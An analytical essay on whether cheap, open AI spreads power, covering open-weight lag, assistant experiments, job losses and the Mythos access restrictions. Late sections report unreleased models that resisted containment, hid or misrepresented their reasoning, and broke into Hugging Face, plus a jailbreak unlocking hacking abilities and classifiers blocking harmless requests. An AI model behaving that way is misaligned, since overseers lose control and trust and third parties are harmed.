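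Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than ten times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the general index, compared with GPT-5's 150. Distillation would help explain how Moonshot got so close with so much less compute, as would better training methods, which Kaplan credits with most of the recent growth in capability at Anthropic and elsewhere.

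The clearest test would be to cut off access and see what happened to the lag. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects abilities gained through distillation to hold up less well as American companies get better at detecting and stopping it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Three months after the advisory, Raschka's figures do not support this prediction, but it may be too soon to tell, because Moonshot could have trained its December model on answers it had collected earlier.

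If distillation turns out to be the core of these companies' strategy, premise 5 is weaker than the short lag suggests. The copying would depend on American companies continuing to sell access to their best models and failing to detect which customers are copying them. A distilled model also tends to trail the model it was trained to imitate, so distillation is better for staying within a few months of the leaders than for overtaking them.

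### Public and non-profit models

Governments and non-profits can also publish models, and they have less commercial reason than companies to stop. The best-known public-sector model is Apertus, which the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so other researchers can check what the model learned from. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does the same with its Olmo models. Most commercial publishers of open weights keep their training data private.

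The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. A public project can evidently get as much compute for a training run as a leading open-weight developer uses. But Apertus performed only about as well as open models from 2024, while Kimi K2.5, published less than five months later, performed close to GPT-5. Apertus lacked most of the later training that teaches a model to reason through hard problems. Its developers also left out material from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, though commercial developers have often used such material.

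People can use Apertus free through a chat service run by a non-profit, and the telecommunications company Swisscom offers it to Swiss businesses. No public model has nearly as large a following as Qwen, but a weaker model with a known origin may still be the better choice for a hospital or ministry that must account for its data. The institution that decides what to train a public model on also answers to a government instead of shareholders, although this still falls far short of giving each user a say.

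### When a few months matter

Prices and lags measure how quickly people get a fixed level of capability, such as a score of 75% on the science test. But power often depends on how a person's AI compares with everyone else's, and a person's AI can improve while falling behind other people's. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that a fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the frontier models of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive.

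Time lags can make the capability gap between open and closed models look small. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model at the time scored 60. Epoch AI's average lag of four months likewise corresponded to a gap of eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

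That hardly matters for many purposes. A tutor that explains algebra correctly is still good enough for a teenager when a richer pupil gets a newer one. The same is true of translating a letter, checking a contract for missing clauses or finding out which benefits someone can claim. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* makes the same point about scientific work, much of which needs a good enough model run thousands of times, for example to read every paper on a topic. Premise 5 holds for these uses, and the benefit grows every year.

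Contests are different because one side's gain is the other's loss, as in Zuckerberg's example of the superintelligent lawyer. A tenant can probably learn from last year's model whether her landlord may keep her deposit, but in court she also needs a model about as good as the landlord's. Negotiation, financial trading and election campaigns work the same way.

In computer security, a few months can determine whether a defender fixes a flaw before an attacker finds it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in this field, compared with six to ten months previously. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that a shorter lag spreads the capability more widely but gives defenders less time to prepare.

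Attackers also don't need the best model if their target is slow to deliver security fixes, because a published fix shows where the weakness is. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to the browser's users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can benefit from open weights too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

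In research, the lag matters more to researchers than to everyone else. The first laboratory to find a new battery material gets the patent, and one that uses a model four months older may get nothing. But once someone publishes a proof or a method, anyone can use it, whichever model found it. AI research is an important exception, because companies keep many of their methods secret.

Cheap capability therefore helps people run their own lives, but it has much less effect on power over other people, which usually depends on having more capability than they do.

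### If the publishers stopped

The open-weight lag depends on a few companies' decisions, and any of them could stop publishing weights. Some have already become more selective. Meta built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba sold access to Qwen 3.6 Plus without publishing its weights, then in August published the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

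A company that is behind can publish its model's weights to attract developers and push down the leaders' prices. It gives up little by doing so, because few customers would have paid a premium for its model. If it catches up, it has more to lose by giving the model away, so the companies most likely to close the gap are also those that would gain most if they stopped publishing. An order from the Chinese government or a shortage of chips could also lead companies to stop. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply.

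Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. If every publisher stopped releasing weights tomorrow, people could still use today's open models to tutor, translate and write code, and the models would get cheaper to run as chips improved. But the lag would grow by a month every month, from Raschka's 93 days to 15 months by early December 2027. The models' knowledge would also go out of date, and nobody could rely on the original developers to correct faults.

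Much would depend on whether one publisher stopped releasing open models or all of them did. If the Chinese companies withdrew and Amazon's Ergo were the best open model left, the lag would grow from about three months to about six. Apertus and Olmo would probably be further behind, but their developers have published enough for others to build on. Even without open models, prices for a fixed level of capability might keep falling if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still competed for customers. People could then rent more capability each year for the same money, but the best model they could keep for themselves would not improve.

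## What people gain from using AI they do not own

Premise 6 is that using capable AI gives people real power. Most people use it on a company's computers and on that company's terms, so the premise has to hold for people who don't own a model. "Use" means having permission to run a model, "ownership" means having a copy of it, and "say" means having a part in deciding how companies build and run it. People often have one of these without the others.

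| Person | Use | Ownership | Say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a free assistant account | Yes, until the company changes or withdraws it | None | None, beyond complaining or leaving |
| Someone who has downloaded an open model | Yes, if she has the hardware | A copy, subject to any licence terms | Full control of her copy, none over the next model |
| A business customer | Yes, under a contract | Usually none | Some, if it spends enough to negotiate |
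| A citizen voting on AI rules | Perhaps none | None | A very small share in rules that bind every developer |

A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI can demand months of notice before its supplier retires a model, while a bakery has to accept the standard terms. The voter in the table may get no direct help from AI, but she is the only person listed who has a formal say in decisions about everybody's models.

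### The dam and the grid

In the summer of 2026 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compared a dozen books and articles on whether AI strengthens or weakens democracy. He noticed that the pessimists were writing about who controls AI and the optimists about who gets to use it, so both could be right. His essay for GeekWire illustrates the distinction with Shasta Dam in California, where a few turbines with few owners generate electricity for a grid that anyone can plug into. Similarly, anyone can rent a frontier model for $20 a month, but about half a dozen companies own the weights and the data centres. Etzioni wants the United States to build the equivalent of the grid for AI, giving all Americans broad, cheap access.

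The comparison with the electric grid is good, but it leaves out the regulation that helps people rely on the grid. In most American states, a utility has to serve every household in its area, and public regulators review its prices. AI companies face no comparable rules. Electricity is also the same for every customer, and a utility can't use it to influence what customers think. Electricity users gained security partly because the public got a say in how utilities operate, and cheap access to AI does not give the public a similar say over AI companies.

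The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* similarly criticises OpenAI's principles because Altman describes two outcomes and leaves out a third, in which a range of providers compete. If decentralisation is measured by access, OpenAI can present itself as a decentralising force while remaining the central provider. The Decoder also asks how the democratic decisions Altman wants would work while AI laboratories put millions of dollars into super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections.

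If people had a say in decisions, AI might help them use it. Etzioni cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind's researchers had 5,734 people in Britain discuss divisive questions such as Brexit and immigration. Participants preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by a human mediator, and the groups ended up less divided. But such statements, like Facebook's user votes, have no effect unless someone with authority has agreed to act on them.

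### Who gains from using an assistant

The best-known evidence that AI helps less skilled people comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% or more, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The study first appeared in April 2023, so it tested an early assistant, and today's models could produce quite different gains.

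Other agents seem to have picked up the best agents' habits from the assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that agents who had used it still worked faster during outages than they had before using it, so they apparently kept some of what they had learned. This is a gain in ability, but the employer owned the tool and decided what to do with the extra output. The best agents may have lost some bargaining power, since their employer could now get similar work from newer staff.

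A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba had mixed results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customer-service agents with AI identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got better ratings. But customers came back within three days as often as before, so the agents apparently weren't solving more of the customers' problems. The tool also disrupted the top performers' work.

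Running a business is less predictable than answering support requests. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen group an assistant based on GPT-4. They could not detect an average effect on revenue and profits. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different parts of it, and such advice is most useful to owners who can tell which suggestions suit their business.

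A more recent experiment points the other way. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a college or university course with people who had completed less, and gave some participants in each group an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

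Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, both groups improved, but the less educated group improved more, and the gap shrank to 0.14. Participants then answered questions about the problem without the assistant. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated participants kept a small part of their gain, but the education gap among people who had used AI widened to 0.20.

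Participants in the Argentine experiment were given all the information they needed and could get a good answer by asking the assistant for one. But the Kenyan owners had to judge which advice fitted their business, then risk their own money on it. AI probably narrows gaps when it can do most of the task and may widen them when the result still depends on the user's judgement. Even in Argentina, the more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised their work with the assistant better.

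Other research supports this explanation without proving it. Cruces and colleagues review a study of more than 160,000 software developers, which found that experienced developers made most of the gains. In a university debating competition, the stronger debaters benefited more. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI narrowed the usual gaps between students with better and worse grades but opened a new one between students who were good and bad at working with AI. Students who knew little about the subject gained the most, but only if they were good at using the tool.

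The benefits also depend on where people live and what work they do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. Within the United States, reported use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Anthropic (2025) found that Claude use per person rises with national income, and suggested that internet connections, regulation, trust and the kinds of jobs people do could all contribute.

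Differences in jobs seem to explain much of why some countries use AI more than others. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimates how much of the work in 101 countries people could hand over to AI agents. The estimate correlates at 0.86 with Claude use, and middle-income countries don't use Claude noticeably less than their mix of jobs would predict. The result covers only one company's product, and that company's models also rated which work was suitable, which may have raised the correlation. If the result is right, cheaper subscriptions alone won't much help a farm worker whose job includes little that an assistant can do.

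People in poorer countries may gain more from using AI for schooling. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that schooling was the most common main purpose for using AI in two-thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries, and leisure in richer ones. Early adopters are unusual, but older, cheaper models are good enough for some uses, including tutoring.

### A tenant and a landlord

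In the previous section, a tenant needed a model about as good as her landlord's to argue in court over her deposit. Suppose that she has one, because both of them use the same assistant, but the landlord can pay for far more of its work. Economists often model such a contest by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort:

tenant's chance = tenant's hours ÷ (tenant's hours + landlord's hours)

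The numbers in this example are invented. Before either side uses AI, the tenant spends two hours reading about the law and the landlord's lawyer spends eight hours on the case. The assistant then gives each of them, for free, work that would take a lawyer 20 hours.

| Situation | Tenant's hours | Landlord's hours | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Both use the free allowance | 22 | 28 | 44% |
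| Landlord buys 180 more hours | 22 | 208 | 10% |
| Landlord buys 180 more, but work beyond 30 hours doesn't help | 22 | 30 (useful) | 42% |

The free allowance more than doubles the tenant's chance, because 20 extra hours make a much bigger difference to someone who started with two than to someone who started with eight. But the landlord can cancel her gain by buying 60 more hours. If he buys more, she is worse off than before either had AI. Falling prices don't solve this, since they also let him buy more hours. She keeps her gain only if the free allowance grows with his purchases or if the extra hours stop being useful.

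Equal access to AI narrows the gap between the two sides in a court case when a modest amount of work is enough, for example when the law is clear and the hearing lasts fifteen minutes. It can widen the gap when each further hour of work produces another objection or expert report that the other side has to answer. Courts can partly control this by limiting the length of documents and hearings.

The landlord would be unlikely to buy 180 hours of work to keep one deposit. But if he owns 400 flats, he can reuse the research in every later dispute, while each tenant starts from the beginning. A tenants' association could also reuse research for its members. The model also leaves out a tenant who would have given up without going to court. She may gain the most from an assistant, even if it only tells her that the landlord has missed a legal deadline.

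Several experiments have tested a related inequality, where one side has a better model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. In some versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

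The participants didn't notice when they got worse deals. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of 28 people who had each model in a different version of the experiment, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. These were colleagues trading small items, so the amounts may not carry over to rents or salaries. But the lack of awareness matters for premise 6, because people who don't know they are getting worse deals have no reason to look for a better agent.

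Simulated negotiations show the same advantage. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned only $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have with strong ones. It warns that shoppers may use small models on their own devices to bargain with merchants that run large ones in the cloud. Small models are the ones households can afford to own, so shoppers who want to own their AI may have to accept slightly worse prices.

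### Whether access preserves bargaining power

People also have power because others need them. Employers need their work, shops need their money and governments need their taxes. Several writers argue that AI could remove this source of power even from people with excellent AI assistants.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson develop the worry about jobs in their book *Power and Progress*. In GeekWire, Etzioni summarises their concern as the possibility that AI will compete with the whole workforce instead of particular occupations. By contrast, telephone exchanges that no longer needed switchboard operators still needed people to build and maintain the equipment. In February 2026, Acemoglu warned that American democracy would not survive the job losses and inequality he expects on the current path.

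David Autor, Acemoglu's colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replies that AI can extend expertise to workers without elite credentials and so rebuild the middle of the labour market. The customer-support and Argentine results fit his argument, because they show less skilled people doing work they could not do before. But neither study shows that these people earn more as a result. Satellite navigation let newcomers work as taxi drivers in cities they had never memorised, but it also made experienced drivers' knowledge less valuable. Whether AI raises wages in the middle will depend on how much more of the work customers want once more people can do it.

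*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that power could concentrate even if everyone has equally good AI. Because people can copy information at almost no cost, competition pushes its price towards zero. Until now, someone could profit from public information by being better than others at finding what was valuable in it. If AI lets everyone do that, the advantage passes to whoever has the capital to act on what they find. Investors would then have reason to pool their money in ever larger funds, which could end in what the paper calls a "capital singularity", with a few actors or even one holding most of the financial and market power.

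For example, a hundred people might use AI to discover that a port needs more refrigerated storage, but only those who can pay for a warehouse will profit. The argument is weaker for products that take little capital. If a hundred people see a need for better bookkeeping software and AI can write it for all of them, competition will probably keep their profits low and give most of the benefit to customers. Vincent and colleagues do not measure which case is more common. They say open models might not be enough, because closed models may stay ahead and people need capital to profit from open ones. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies, which would give these producers a say even if they don't own a model.

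*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from markets to governments and culture. It distinguishes deliberate influence, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, from the influence people have because society can't function without them. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and workers would be less able to steer the economy through what they buy. Strikes would lose their force, and a government that taxed AI profits would depend less on its citizens.

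In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might still get richer through investments or government payments, but their part in economic decisions would shrink. In the absolute version, they could no longer afford necessities because AI operations would outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could happen even if everything in the broad-access scenario came true, including a free and very capable assistant for every person. Kulveit and colleagues also think power could pass to AI systems themselves, not only to the people who own them.

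Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil money have less reason to educate their people or keep them healthy, because their income doesn't depend on productive citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces labour to have the same effect on governments and companies. One sign would be a rise in the share of tax revenue that comes from companies. That share was 11.5% in the average wealthy country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

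Drago and Laine's own examples show that the outcome isn't automatic. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil income. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and both had long-ruling autocrats. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea 109 infants per thousand were still dying. Drago and Laine answer that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and that Oman's ruler spent money on his people partly because he feared a revolt. They doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

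Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because retired people vote. This suggests that a say in government can protect people after employers stop needing them. The example is only partly reassuring, since pensioners earned their claims through decades of work, and younger workers expect to need the same protection later. Norway's history also suggests that people should secure a say in government before the money arrives.

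In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that worsen disempowerment but neglect those that might stop it, such as protest, organised opposition and changes in public opinion. The criticism is fair as a point about forecasting, because people who are losing their livelihoods rarely stay quiet. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and culture, which would make resistance harder, but nobody has measured whether this influence is stronger than the resistance.

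None of these arguments is a reason to oppose broad access. Drago and Laine want to spread AI to ordinary people, in forms that help them work instead of replacing them, but they do not think this is enough without more democratic institutions and better protection against catastrophes.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that companies adopting AI would first hire fewer junior staff and only later dismiss people. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, describes a similar pattern. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment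 has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from companies not hiring people rather than from layoffs.

In the year to June 2026, the share of job ads for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This difference is the report's strongest evidence that AI caused the drop, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of it.

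The timing supports their caution. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the main white-collar industries began losing jobs in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. Companies can't have automated many jobs with it that quickly, so something else must have started the decline. AI may have prolonged the decline. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on assuming that growth would otherwise have continued at its earlier rate.

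Employers report a more positive picture. Strada Institute's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Both sets of findings could be accurate. The survey covers all industries and counts employers rather than jobs, so a company that hired five more people could offset one that hired 500 fewer.

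If AI reduces hiring, workers will lose bargaining power well before most of them lose their jobs, because an employee with no other offers has little leverage to ask for a raise. The economist Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, therefore wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people whose jobs disappear. He proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

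## The safety case for restricting access

Premise 7, that wide access is safe enough to permit, had no close counterpart in the debate over social media. A lie posted on Facebook does harm only if people read it and act on it, whereas someone with a sufficiently capable AI might be able to break into a hospital's computers, or get help making a dangerous virus, without persuading anyone. People who wanted to reduce the harms of social media usually also wanted its owners to have less power. With AI these two aims can conflict, because the obvious way to keep a dangerous capability from the wrong people is to let a few organisations decide who gets it.

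The case for restriction depends partly on numbers:

expected attackers = number of users × share who would attempt serious harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in ten million would use a certain capability to attack a hospital. If a billion people have it, we should expect 100 attackers. If only 10,000 people have it, and they are as likely to attack as anyone else, there is about one chance in 1,000 that any of them is an attacker. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would reduce the 100 to one, so restricting access isn't the only way to lower the risk. The calculation also doesn't include what the 10,000 might do with their advantage over everyone else.

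### Equal access and its critics

In early 2023 Altman sent a draft of OpenAI's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, to Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One sentence in the draft called for the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be shared widely and fairly. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, published that March, Soares supported sharing the benefits but objected to the rest of the sentence, which Altman left unchanged. Soares guessed that the first AGIs could give whoever controlled them a decisive advantage over the whole world, and he compared equal access to "a nuclear bomb in every household". He thought similar access for everyone would become critical later, once the period of greatest danger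 had passed.

Soares wrote that OpenAI seemed to be on track to get everyone killed, so he was not asking anyone to trust it. He also wrote that accidents were a far greater risk than misuse, and that he opposed a small group taking personal control of the world. His comparison to a nuclear bomb fits only if early AGI is that decisive. A model that helps its user attack one company's network is dangerous, but the company can defend itself with a similar model, whereas a household can't use one nuclear bomb to defend itself against another.

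Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, warned about social media at the TED conference in 2017 and returned in April 2025 with a talk about AI, published as Harris (2025), *The Narrow Path*. He described two directions society could take with AI. "Let It Rip" means publishing models and deregulating, so that every business and every 16-year-old has the latest AI. He expected this to lead to chaos, with more fraud and hacking and new biological dangers. "Lock It Down" means leaving AI to a few trusted companies or the state. He expected this to lead to dystopia, and asked whom the audience would trust with a million times more power than anyone else. Harris wants a narrow path between the two, on which power comes with matching responsibility, through measures such as making developers liable for harmful products and protecting employees who reveal dangers.

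Harris put his two outcomes on separate axes of a graph, although people often treat them as opposite ends of a scale. A society could suffer from both at once if swindlers used cheap open models while a few companies kept much stronger ones for themselves.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, answered the general argument for restriction in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). He accepts that the risks are real but points out that governments have long used threats to justify taking away people's freedoms. There were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Barak believes that in both cases people later realised the loss of liberty had not been worth it. He concludes that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence,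 whether a government, a safety-conscious laboratory or an AI system.

Barak also gives a reason to doubt that restrictions would be as temporary as Soares hoped. He thinks a centralised route might fail to reach a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes. Whoever controlled access during the dangerous period would probably also decide when it was over.

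Barak's historical examples show that governments can overreact to real threats, but they are less useful for deciding how to respond to a threat that could kill a million people before anyone had the benefit of hindsight. In a longer Windows on Theory essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because cheap programming makes it easier to fix flaws and a small hospital could afford round-the-clock protection. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he would restrict what models answer to allow time for other defences, such as early detection of viruses and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In general he favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

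Barak concedes that even in computer security, attackers may adopt new tools sooner than defenders. That could justify giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do in April 2026.

### The release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. The company judged that such models could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to secure their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

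The benefits could reach far more people than the partners who had access. When Apple or Google fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But the partners included some of the world's largest companies, which could protect themselves first. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the research institute IAPS did not object to the principle of early access for defenders, but it described the programme as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies.

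That description leaves out the smaller maintainers. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme. They are in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and each had to meet security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so outside evidence matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding flaws from turning them into working attacks. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, on an index that combines about 15 tests, mostly of writing attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security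 Institute, also found a step up from earlier models.

The improvement in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's free credits had paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the capabilities were more than hype, and that a wide release would probably have forced organisations to fix flaws much faster to avoid a rise in successful attacks.

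Anthropic therefore had a good reason for caution, but the restriction could only delay wide access to such capability. Open models were six to seven months behind in this field, so one would match Mythos Preview by about November, or somewhat later because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

### Restricting tasks instead of people

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model. In Fable 5, the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it to its existing security partners.

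The classifiers covered computer security and most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but more than 95% of sessions never triggered them. The public loses much less this way than if the whole model were withheld. Someone planning a business or learning statistics gets the full capability, while a biologist with a legitimate question may have to apply for special access. By November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on one test of scientific work, close to the 75.3% scored by Mythos 5.2.

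The safeguards helped Anthropic in other ways. One classifier screened for attempts at distillation, and Anthropic justified it by the danger that copies would circulate without safeguards. That danger is real, but blocking copies also protects the company's lead. Anthropic also began requiring business customers to let it keep their data from these models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. It promised not to train on the data, but customers who wanted the best model had to accept more surveillance.

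### When the government withdrew a model

Three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, but said that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

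The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger version's full hacking abilities. The two accounts differ on how serious the problem was, and neither side published enough for outsiders to tell which is right.

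Anthropic had no formal hearing before it lost the right to sell its best product. Fortune (2026) reported that its executives negotiated privately with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and it lifted the remaining controls on June 30, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. For several days, selected institutions had Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public had neither version. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

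Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no public evidence that the June order was punishment for that refusal. But a company has a strong reason to please a government that can switch off its products, and Anthropic afterwards promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. Barak's warning about threats and freedom applies to this kind of power even when the officials using it are sincere.

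Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its customers could ask for something similar, since they lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks and had no part in the talks.

### Models that stay inside the company

The strongest models may never reach the public. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep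 future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security.

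The sources were anonymous, and stories about frighteningly powerful models can impress investors. But many of these employees were criticising their own executives, who they feared would put profit before safety. There is also public evidence that strong unreleased models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

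That break-in exposes a weakness in the argument for keeping models internal. Restricting a model to the company helps prevent customers from misusing it, but the model can still escape control from the company's own computers. The better remedy for that danger may be not to train the model. Internal use also doesn't stop the company's leaders from misusing it.

The gap between internal and public models is a measure of concentration that the number of users can't capture. Suppose the length of task that the best AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, and a company always waits the same time before releasing a model. Its advantage over the public is then

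advantage = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

With an invented doubling time of four months, the results are:

| Delay before release | Length of task the company's AI can do, compared with the public's |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times as long |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 8 months | 4 times |
| 12 months | 8 times |

In every row, the public's AI can do tasks eight times as long after a year, and it could be free for everyone on Earth, but the company's advantage stays the same. If the company stops releasing new models, its advantage keeps growing.

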